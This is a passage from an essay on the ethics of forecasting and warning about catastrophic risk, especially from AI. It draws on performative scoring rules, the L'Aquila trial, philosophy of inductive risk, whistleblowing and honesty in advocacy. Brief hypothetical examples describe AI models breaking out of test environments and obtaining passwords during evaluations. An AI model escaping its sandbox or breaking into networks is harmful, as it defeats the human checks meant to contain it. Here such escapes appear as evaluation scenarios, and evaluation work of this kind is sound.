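| Congress requires testing | 0.92 | 0.0016 | 20% |
| Congress does not | 0.64 | 0.04 | 4% |

If Congress requires testing and there is no blackout, the forecaster gets an excellent score for her 4% forecast, but nobody learns whether her 20% forecast for a blackout without the law was right. No outcome can test the difference of 16 percentage points between the two, which is the benefit she claims for the law and what a senator most needs to know.

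This means she can exaggerate with little effect on her expected score. Suppose she believes the chance without testing is 10% but publishes 20% because she wants the law to pass. If the law has a 90% chance of passing, her expected score worsens by only 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.1)², or 0.001.

An unconditional forecast gives a forecaster a different bad incentive if it influences the outcome. She expects a better score when the event is easier to predict, so if she cared only about her score, she would publish whichever forecast made the outcome most certain, even if that outcome was a disaster. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) examines ways to avoid this. In one, the forecaster treats the effect of her forecast as fixed while she chooses her figure, so she aims only to be accurate and doesn't try to bring about the outcome that would give her the best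 score.

A forecast of what will happen "if" a law passes can also be mistaken for a claim about the law's effect. Patients who arrive at hospital by ambulance die more often than those who come by taxi because they tend to be sicker. Similarly, Congress might require testing only after a frightening incident, and blackouts might then be more common in the futures with a law than in those without, even if the law helped. A forecaster who wants to guide a decision should say that she means the effect of the law with everything else unchanged.

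A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay at AI Snake Oil doubts that anyone can say what would happen with AI if people did nothing, as forecasters can with an asteroid, because companies try to make their systems controllable simply in order to sell them. The commenter concludes that probabilities of catastrophe are useless. That goes too far, since a forecaster can compare outcomes with and without one specific law, assuming that companies otherwise do whatever they would do anyway. But she has to define the law precisely. For example, people could argue for years about whether the voluntary accord of September 2026, which promised outside auditors, counted as "outside testing".

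### Checking a warning before the deadline

The Swedish engineers moved the clock forward before the year 2000 to see what would happen. Chrysler did the same at a car plant in 1997, and the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out.

Researchers can test the same AI model the same way with a safeguard on and then off, even though they can't set its clock to the day of a catastrophe and see what happens. If the model breaks out of its test environment in 20 of 100 trials without the safeguard and 4 of 100 with it, they have observed both conditions, which is never possible with a historical event, and have good evidence that the safeguard works in the test. Estimating how often a breakout would lead to a disaster is a separate and harder problem.

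A forecaster can also name indicators that should change first if she is right. The consultancy Gartner estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would come during 1999, as companies began to process dates in the following year, which implied roughly half as many failures in 1999 as in 2000. Quiggin noted that no critical system was reported to have failed, and took this as a strong sign that few would. An AI forecaster could similarly say how many serious incidents she expects next year with and without a new rule.

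Near misses help for the same reason, provided that someone investigates how close they came to causing harm. If an agent reaches a power company's network and an alarm stops it, the alarm worked. If the agent gets in and does no harm for no obvious reason, the company was lucky, which is less reassuring.

Comparing places that acted on a warning with places that didn't is harder for AI than it was for Y2K. If one state requires incident controls and its neighbour doesn't, researchers can compare their rates of AI fraud. But a company that must build a safer model for California will probably sell the same one in Nevada, just as Y2K patches reached Italy. No comparison is possible for human extinction, because a catastrophe that began in a country without safeguards would also kill people in countries that had them.

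### Whether warnings speed up AI

Jonah's warning made the disaster it predicted less likely. Some people think warnings about AI have made disaster more likely, by convincing investors and rivals that the technology is powerful enough to be worth racing for.

In February 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about superintelligence, had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI. According to Altman, Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, had helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took it seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

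There is some evidence for this besides Altman's word. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a 2010 conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with several others that December. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly over safety concerns, and built a competitor.

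The same email also contains the usual reply, that developers were racing anyway. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and neural networks were by then clearly useful for recognising images and speech, so companies had a reason to invest whether or not they had heard of superintelligence. Altman was also describing his own motives, and he may have credited his best-known critic because it amused him. The history is good evidence that warnings influenced who built AI and why, but weaker evidence that they made AI arrive sooner, because nobody can know what would have happened if Yudkowsky had kept quiet.

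The content of a warning probably affects how it changes the outcome. Merton described two nations that believe war is inevitable, arm themselves against each other, and so help bring it about. A government warned that its rival will soon have an overwhelming weapon has a reason to hurry. If the warning is instead that nobody who builds the weapon will be able to control it, the government has a reason to stop, provided it believes its rival will stop too. Many warnings about AI contain both messages, and an audience can act on whichever it prefers.

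*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) has a simple formula for a forecast that pulls the outcome towards itself:

true chance after publication = α × published chance + (1 − α) × chance without publication

α measures how far publishing a forecast moves the actual chance of an event towards the published figure, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). If very capable AI had a 40% chance of arriving by 2030, and forecasters published 80%, an α of 0.1 would raise the chance to 44%. Nobody has measured α for AI, but it was probably larger in 2010, when few people were working towards human-level AI, than in 2026, when several large companies were.

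A warning can speed AI up and still be worth giving. Suppose a warning about a certain kind of AI raises the chance that such an AI will be built by 2030 from 40% to 44%, and that the AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Without the warning, the risk of catastrophe is 4% (0.4 × 0.1). With the warning, the risk rises to 4.4% if the warning only attracts money and safety doesn't improve. If the warning also leads people to reduce the 10% chance to about 9.1%, the risk stays at 4%, and any larger reduction makes the warning worthwhile.

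### When a warning points out a temptation

Psychologists have found a similar effect in individuals. Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues (2026), in *Warning*, studied useful, accurate warnings that led more people to do what they warned against. Their explanation is that a warning draws attention to behaviour that usually turns out well, and people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare losses.

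If a link gives a user £1 on 95% of clicks and costs him £50 on the rest, he loses an average of £1.55 a click. But if a warning makes him curious and he tries the link ten times, he has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of never seeing a loss, and he may well decide that the warning was silly. Erev and colleagues' model predicts that a warning will backfire at first when people would otherwise hardly have considered the behaviour, and that people will do the risky thing more as they gain experience when the chance of a loss is low. An experiment on risky clicks supported both predictions, and two further experiments, on danger zones and misinformation, extended them to more complicated situations.

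Building AI resembles this in some ways. It brings in money now, while a catastrophe would be rare, and each model a company releases without disaster makes the next one feel safer. In 2010 a warning could also introduce an investor to an idea he would never otherwise have considered, but that is no longer true of any technology investor.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. The participants made small choices repeatedly, whereas a company's directors can hire experts to estimate a risk they have never experienced. A company that would bear only part of the harm may also go ahead even if it estimates the odds accurately. Erev and colleagues' result applies more directly to warnings about misuse. Few people will have thought of a new way to commit fraud with a chatbot until a newspaper warns them about it, and the method will probably work the first few times they try it.

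## What forecasters owe an audience that is free to decline

People act on what experts tell them about a danger, so careless advice can do harm. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, on 6 April 2009, prosecutors charged six scientists and a government official with manslaughter because some of the dead had stayed indoors after hearing that there was nothing to worry about.

### The L'Aquila trial

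Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila since October 2008, including more than 100 in March 2009. Walls cracked, and schools often closed as a precaution. Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur seismologist, claimed to have evidence from radon gas that an earthquake was coming. On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks. A tremor of about magnitude 4 followed that afternoon.

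*Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2018) reconstructs what officials did next from more than 1,100 pages of trial documents. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Department of Civil Protection, rang a regional councillor to complain about the announcement. He said he would send the country's best earthquake scientists to L'Aquila as a "media move", because "we want to reassure and calm people". He also told her they would say that a hundred small tremors release energy and so prevent a big one.

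The scientists met for an hour the next evening. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who chaired the meeting, added that L'Aquila was in an earthquake zone and would have a large one sooner or later, so the only defence was better buildings and planning.

Residents heard a different message on television, which broadcast an interview that Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had recorded before the meeting. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* quotes him as saying that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger" because the tremors were discharging energy. He suggested that people drink a glass of Montepulciano wine instead of worrying. The earthquake came six days later, at 3.32 a.m. According to the prosecution, 29 of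 the people who died would have gone outside if they had not been reassured.

In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven defendants and sentenced each to six years in prison. He wrote that their task was to assess the risk and help prevent harm, and "was certainly not to predict the earthquake" (quoted in UPI, 2013), although many scientists thought he had punished them for failing to predict it. The court objected to the reassurance because, as Scotti explains in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, if science can't predict an earthquake, it can't predict that there won't be one either. Billi also considered each death separately and excluded some, including that of an elderly woman whose roof fell too fast for her to escape, whatever anyone had told her.

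An appeal court cleared the six scientists in November 2014. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for 13 of the 29 deaths and reduced his sentence to two years. A year later the Supreme Court confirmed both decisions. Imperiale and Vanclay compare how the first two courts saw the scientists' duties:

| Question | Trial court, 2012 | Appeal court, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to inform the public accurately? | The department and the scientists | The department alone |
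| Did the scientists know that the meeting had a public purpose? | Yes | Nobody had proved it |
| Should they have assessed the weak buildings? | Yes | It was irrelevant to the meeting's purpose |
| Should they have corrected misleading official statements? | Yes | No |

The courts agreed that anyone who informs the public about a risk must do so accurately, but disagreed about whether that duty applied to the scientists. One observer quoted in Physics World thought the split outcome appropriate because it was De Bernardinis who had played down the risk in public. Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues (2015), in *The l'Aquila trial*, likewise argue that the reassurance did not come from the experts' meeting. Imperiale and Vanclay are much more critical of the scientists. They call the meeting a political stunt and point out that Barberi and another participant each rang Bertolaso that night to tell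 him it had gone "as instructed".

The appeal judges also held that the scientists had no reason in 2009 to think that the tremors made a large earthquake more likely. *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that the seismologist Francesco Mulargia called this false. He said that 99 out of 100 such swarms are not followed by a large earthquake, but that a swarm is still an important warning sign. A 1% chance would hardly justify evacuating a whole city, but it might well persuade a family in a cracked building to sleep in the car. People who heard "no danger" had no reason to consider doing that.

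An AI researcher could be in the scientists' position if her employer cites her tests as proof that a model is safe when they don't show that. By the appeal court's reasoning, the employer is responsible for the false statement. But once she knows that people trust the statement because her name is attached to it, she has a strong moral reason to correct it, whatever the law requires.

Punishing experts for bad advice can also make their advice worse. EPS News' *The L'Aquila sentences* (2015) reports that fear of liability made some scientists overcautious and led them to raise exaggerated alarms. If courts punish false reassurance but never false alarms, experts are safest warning about everything. It is fairer to judge experts by whether their statements matched what they knew at the time.

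### How sure an expert has to be

People can die if a claim that there is no danger is wrong. Philosophers call the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk", and they disagree about whether scientists should weigh it themselves.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists must make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want far more evidence before declaring that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than before declaring that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start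 an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, bases a similar view on ordinary morality. Everybody has a duty not to be reckless or negligent, so scientists must consider what will happen if they are wrong. Her best-known example concerns slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours, because some growths were borderline. Counting borderline growths as cancer may lead to needless regulation, but excluding them may leave people exposed to a poison.

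According to Douglas, scientists' values may affect how much evidence they demand, but scientists may not use those values as evidence. For example, fear of a disaster is a good reason to run more tests, but it doesn't justify misreporting the results.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same examples. He thought scientists should only say how probable hypotheses are, not accept or reject them. If a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus, the probability that the batch is safe might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. The scientist can't tell from the statement "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" who will receive it, so she can't weigh the harm of a mistake. She can give the probability to people who do know.

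Rudner had anticipated this reply, and said that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 90% sure of something is different from accepting a claim about how sure one is. That answers the logical point, but the scientist still has to decide when she has done enough work to publish the figure.

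The philosopher Gregor Betz argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that careful wording can avoid the problem. A scientist who can't justify an exact probability can give a range, or say only that the evidence doesn't rule something out. If she hedges enough, her claim becomes so safe that she needs no special view about the harm of error to make it. His example is the IPCC's reports on climate change. The philosopher Stephen John replied in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims.

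### An AI evaluator's report

These arguments can be tried out on an evaluator whose job is to say whether a new AI model is dangerous. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it could break into a power company's network. Two bodies want her advice, and the sums below are invented:

| | Loss from treating a dangerous model as safe | Loss from treating a safe model as dangerous | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
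| Regulator deciding on public release | £1,000 million | £50 million | 4.8% |
| Hospital running the model offline | £10 million | £50 million | 83% |

The regulator should treat the model as dangerous if p × 1,000 is more than (1 − p) × 50, that is, if p is above 50/1,050, or 4.8%. The hospital's threshold is 50/60, or 83%. If p is 10%, the regulator should block the release and the hospital should go ahead. Jeffrey is right on this point, because the evaluator would have misled the hospital by writing only "dangerous" and the regulator by writing only "safe".

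But she needs evidence for the 10%. Suppose she runs the model 100 times and it never clearly succeeds. If its true success rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes (0.97^100). To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 runs. As Rudner argues, whether 100 runs are enough depends on how much damage one success would do.

She may also have borderline cases, as the pathologists did. For example, the model might have obtained a password in eight of the 100 runs but not used it. The success rate is then 8% if she counts those runs as break-ins and zero if she doesn't.

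Betz could tell her to report that 100 runs produced no clear break-ins and eight doubtful ones, and that even if the doubtful ones don't count, the runs can't rule out a true rate of up to 3%. She should, but her values would still affect the work, because she made hundreds of smaller decisions about which tools to give the model and when to stop trying, and nobody would read a report that hedged every one of them. Her readers may also need a plain answer. If the company's rule is to release the model unless she reports a danger, somebody has to decide whether "I can't rule it out" counts as reporting one.

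The evaluator can therefore leave the final decision to others, but she still has to make some of the judgements that lead up to it. She can tell them which way she leaned in doubtful cases and why. It also helps if the regulator sets its threshold before the tests begin, so that nobody can change it to suit the result.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

Experts who speak to the public have to leave out most of what they know. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, thought this put them in a "double ethical bind". Schneider (1988) used the phrase in an editorial for a scientific journal, and again a year later in an interview with *Discover* magazine that his critics quoted for decades.

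As scientists, he said in the interview, researchers have promised to tell the whole truth, including all their doubts. As human beings, they also want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which requires public support and extensive media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," he said, and say little about any doubts. He said that no formula could solve the problem and that each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", then added, "I hope that means being both."

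Critics usually omitted that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in the American Physical Society's newsletter, attributing to Schneider the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Schneider (1996) replied that he had been complaining about soundbites, which leave no time for either the caveats or the full range of dangers. He recommended that scientists look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and that they write at every length, from editorials to books, so that anyone who hears the short version can look up the rest.

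The full quotation shows that Schneider did not recommend lying, but a "balance" between honesty and effectiveness still suggests trading some of one for more of the other. The remedies he proposes are better than that wording. A short statement can be entirely honest if it gives people the right idea of the odds. "There is about a 5% chance" is about as short as "this could kill us all", and it includes the main uncertainty.

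Schneider also wanted scientists to tell their audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice about values. He did not think this required them to keep quiet about policy. Stanford News Service's *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* reports that he asked at a 2001 seminar whether "scientific advocate" was a contradiction in terms, and said the answer would have been a resounding yes twenty years earlier.

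### The case against complete openness

Being open about doubts can backfire if people expect science to be tidier than it is. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad, so an institution that cared only about trust would have a reason to lie. As a remedy, the paper proposes teaching the public that science is fallible.

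John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He argues that people can learn from experts in several ways, not all of which depend on these virtues. A geologist who privately doubts a well-supported theory can still tell a class what the evidence shows, and the students will learn something true from an insincere speaker. Openness can also mislead. A reader who sees scientists' private emails, with their rivalries and arguments over awkward data, may mistake normal research for fraud.

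John is right that openness does not automatically make people better informed. Most people don't want the computer code behind a weather forecast. But withholding information because people might misunderstand it has a bad history. In a reply to John, Moore (2018) cites a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors would choose not to tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore uses the survey to argue that experts often distrust the public, too. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects the idea that experts may lie or conceal things to keep the public's trust.

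An agency that hides its doubts so that more people will believe it can end up with fewer who do. Suppose 50% of people will believe an agency that admits its doubts and 60% will believe one that hides them, but only 20% will if a journalist finds out. With a 30% chance of discovery, hiding the doubts gives an average of 48% (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20), which is worse than admitting them. The same is true for any chance of discovery above 25%. These figures are invented, but an organisation that warns about AI has many rivals with a motive to expose it.

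### Advocates and honest brokers

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. imagines a visitor who asks where to eat in an unfamiliar town. An "issue advocate" recommends one restaurant and tries to persuade the visitor to eat there. An "honest broker" hands over a guide to all the restaurants and lets the visitor choose. Pielke thinks a democracy needs both. He objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who claims to be giving only the facts while steering the visitor towards a favourite.

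He also distinguishes two kinds of political question. If a tornado is heading for a hall full of people, they all want to survive, so an accurate forecast nearly settles what they should do. No fact will settle the question of abortion, because people disagree about values. AI has elements of both. Hardly anybody wants human extinction, but people disagree about the odds and about how much medical progress or personal freedom they would give up to reduce them. A researcher who says "the science shows that we must stop" is treating AI like the tornado. If she said instead "I think the chance of extinction is 5%, and I would give up a great deal to avoid it", her audience could accept the estimate but reject the sacrifice.

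### Campaigning on jobs when the fear is extinction

When campaigners tested messages on Americans, those about jobs and children did better than those about extinction. A researcher whose real fear is extinction therefore has a practical reason to talk about jobs, and has to decide whether that would be honest.

Emphasizing one reason over another is not in itself deceptive. A dentist may tell a teenager that brushing prevents bad breath, although she cares more about gum disease. Brushing does prevent bad breath, so the teenager loses nothing by not hearing about gums. Similarly, a researcher who believes that AI threatens jobs, and asks for a law that would protect them, may lead with jobs even if another risk worries her more.

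It is different if the law wouldn't do what a campaigner's audience thinks it would. A lorry driver might sign a petition to limit the training of new AI models because a campaigner told him it would save his job. If driverless lorries already run on older models, the limit won't save it. Everything the campaigner said about job losses may have been true, but she got his signature by letting him misunderstand what he was signing.

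A motive can also matter in its own right, because people use it to judge how far a campaign will go. A union might support a researcher's bill on workplace AI, then withdraw its support on learning that she wants to shut down the industry that employs its members. If she knows the union would withdraw and hides her aim, she is withholding information it would consider decisive.

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed asking whether someone could defend a deception openly to the people it affects. The researcher can imagine telling a town meeting, "My greatest fear is that AI will kill everyone. I'm talking about jobs tonight because I worry about those too, and because this bill would protect them." She has little to hide unless her plan depends on the audience not hearing this, in which case she has a concealed motive.

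The other writers would advise her somewhat differently. Under Schneider's remedies, she could give a short speech about jobs if her longer writings set out her fear of extinction. Pielke would let her campaign as an advocate but not pose as a neutral labour economist. John's argument is the most permissive, since people can learn true things about jobs from someone with another motive. But John is writing about how people learn facts from scientists, whereas the lorry driver has misunderstood a political request.

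The campaign could also win the researcher what she asked for without affecting the danger she was worried about. If politicians hear only about jobs, they may pay for retraining and consider the matter closed.

### After the audience has said no

If the researcher is completely honest, and the minister or chief executive understands her but declines to act, her next step should depend largely on their reason, so it is worth asking them why.

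Repeating a warning makes sense if something has changed, such as the evidence, the minister or the date of the decision. Roger Boisjoly was right to keep arguing on the night before the Challenger launch, because the decision was hours away and could not be reversed. If a researcher sends the same letter every month, the minister has no new reason to agree and may stop reading the letters.

Better evidence is the natural answer to doubt. If an executive says a test proved nothing because the engineers turned off the safeguards, the researcher can rerun it with the safeguards on, and she should be willing to find that the executive was right. If the executive objects to the expense instead, she should propose a cheaper precaution.

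When an audience declines a warning, another lawful authority may have the power to act. The officials with the final say over the Challenger launch never heard the engineers' objection, so they had no chance to consider it. Taking a warning to a board, a regulator or a legislature still respects other people's right to decide, because it leaves the decision to someone entitled to make it. It can also mean breaking a confidence and losing a job, and legal protection for AI employees who do this is patchy.

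In the 1980s, the philosopher Richard De George proposed conditions for going public about a dangerous product. He had in mind the engineers of the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In his view, an employee may go public if the product threatens serious harm, she has told her superior, and she has then tried every other route inside the company. She has a *duty* to do so only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm.

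De George's last two conditions protect employees from having to ruin themselves for nothing. Critics have objected that they are too lenient, since a company can free its staff from the duty by withholding the documents. The conditions would also rarely require a researcher to warn the public about an unlikely catastrophe, however severe, because she can seldom document a 5% risk to everyone's satisfaction. It may be better to require less evidence as the possible harm rises, as Rudner would.

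Resigning is clearly right if staying would require a forecaster to lie to the public or do work she believes is indefensible. Other cases are harder to judge. The British philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and get faster results. Williams used the story to argue that a person's integrity can't be treated as just one more consequence to weigh. Many worried employees of AI companies face a similar choice about whether to leave, since a careless researcher may replace a careful one. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought his warning an enormous audience, but he can no longer see what the company's next model does.

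A forecaster may stop giving warnings that nobody acts on, since she has no duty to keep trying for a lifetime and someone else may do it better. If she stops, she should leave her evidence where others can find it. If she has changed her mind, she should say so as publicly as she gave the warning, because people may still be relying on it.

### Whether a warning passes on responsibility

Bill Durodié observes in *Do Warnings Work?* that a warning transfers some responsibility to people who may never have asked for it, and that they may see the warning as a way of avoiding blame. For example, a café that prints "contents may be hot" on its cups protects itself at least as much as its customers.

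Responsibility shifts when someone understands a warning, could act on it, and chooses not to for reasons of their own. A walker who has read the tide table and crosses the causeway anyway can't blame the harbour master. Durodié thinks officials too readily treat such refusals as ignorance. He says healthcare workers led the widespread refusal of the swine flu vaccine in 2009, and that their own experience of the virus informed their decision.

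When someone declines to act on a warning, the forecaster keeps much more of the responsibility if other people are in danger. If a gas engineer tells a landlord that a boiler is leaking and the landlord does nothing, the tenants have not agreed to the risk, and the engineer should tell them too. A company's board that rejects a warning about AI is in the landlord's position, because it can accept a risk to its shareholders' money but can't consent on behalf of everyone else.

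People who help cause a danger are still responsible for it after they warn others about it. A driver whose brakes have failed should shout a warning, but he still has to steer away from pedestrians. AI companies that warn of catastrophe while building more powerful models may have good reasons to continue, but their warnings don't justify it.

### Why a refusal does not justify exaggeration

A forecaster who honestly puts a risk at 5%, and whose warning has achieved nothing, may be tempted to say 50%. The argument for doing so is that a rule against lying seems hard to justify when a lie would save millions of lives. Most people would lie to a murderer who asked where his intended victim was hiding.

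Unlike the murderer, the forecaster's audience has a right to the information. A senator who hears that the risk is 5% and declines to act may think that 5% is too low to justify the proposed law, or that the law won't help. If the forecaster says 50% instead, she overrules that judgement without answering it. She also has to be right that the danger is real, that the precaution works, that people will believe her and that nobody will find out. Nobody else checks her reasoning, and she has already decided to lie when she checks it herself.

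Anyone can also use this excuse, because people who are sincerely mistaken about a danger feel just as frustrated as people who are right. Suppose 100 forecasters each warn of a disaster. Ninety think theirs has a 5% chance and ten think theirs has a 50% chance, but all of them announce 50%. Their average estimate is really 9.5%, so sensible listeners will learn to treat an announced 50% as 9.5%, and the ten forecasters who believe 50% will have no way to convey it.

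Officials can use the same argument to hide a danger. Bertolaso wanted to calm people frightened by an amateur's predictions, and may have thought it was for their own good. Anyone who thinks a forecaster may exaggerate a risk to protect the public has to explain why an official may not play one down for the same reason.

### What listeners owe in return

An audience that is free to decline a warning still has some duties to the person who gives it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the British philosopher Miranda Fricker described one way to fail in those duties, which she calls testimonial injustice. It occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves because of prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is.

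One of Fricker's examples comes from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her fiancé, Dickie. Dickie's father brushes her off by saying that there is female intuition, and then there are facts. His prejudice about women harms him as well as her, because he wants to know what happened to his son and it keeps him from listening to the person who has worked it out. Fricker's remedy is for hearers to notice when prejudice may be lowering their opinion of a speaker and to correct for it.

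Disbelief can be mistaken without being unjust. If Dickie's father had weighed Marge's evidence fairly and found it too thin, he would have been mistaken but would not have treated her unjustly. The same applies to a minister who reads a warning about AI carefully and is not convinced. It would be unjust to dismiss the warning because the researcher who wrote it is young, foreign or a woman. It is less clear whether it would be unjust to dismiss it because the researcher belongs to an odd subculture that worries about the end of the world. Membership might be evidence about the researcher's judgement, but it is a poor substitute for reading the argument.

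What listeners owe a forecaster depends on their power, though none of them owes her belief or obedience. A private citizen may ignore a warning about AI, because nobody has time to examine every alarm. An official who decides on other people's behalf should make sure that someone competent examines a serious warning, and should give reasons for rejecting it, so that the forecaster knows whether to bring better evidence or a cheaper proposal. The official should also not punish her for carefully warning of something that then doesn't happen. Nobody should report a forecast of a 5% chance that the world will end as a prediction that it will.

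### Agreed and disputed duties

All of these writers would expect a claim about danger to rest on adequate evidence, and none of them would let a scientist count her hopes or fears as part of it. That includes John. He denies that honesty is a basic duty, but his argument is about how people can learn from experts, and nobody learns anything from an invented figure. Nor do any of them think that a probability by itself tells people what to do. They disagree about more specific duties:

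| Disputed duty | In favour | Against or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Report how likely a danger is and leave all weighing of harm to others | Jeffrey, Betz | Rudner, Douglas |
| Be open and honest even when it lowers trust | Kelsall | John |
| Correct officials who misuse one's advice | The trial court at L'Aquila | The appeal court |
| Go public without documents or much hope of success | De George's critics | De George |

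A forecaster can meet the stricter standard on openness fairly easily, by publishing her probability, evidence and motives. Correcting an employer or going public may end her career, so it matters a great deal which side is right about those duties.
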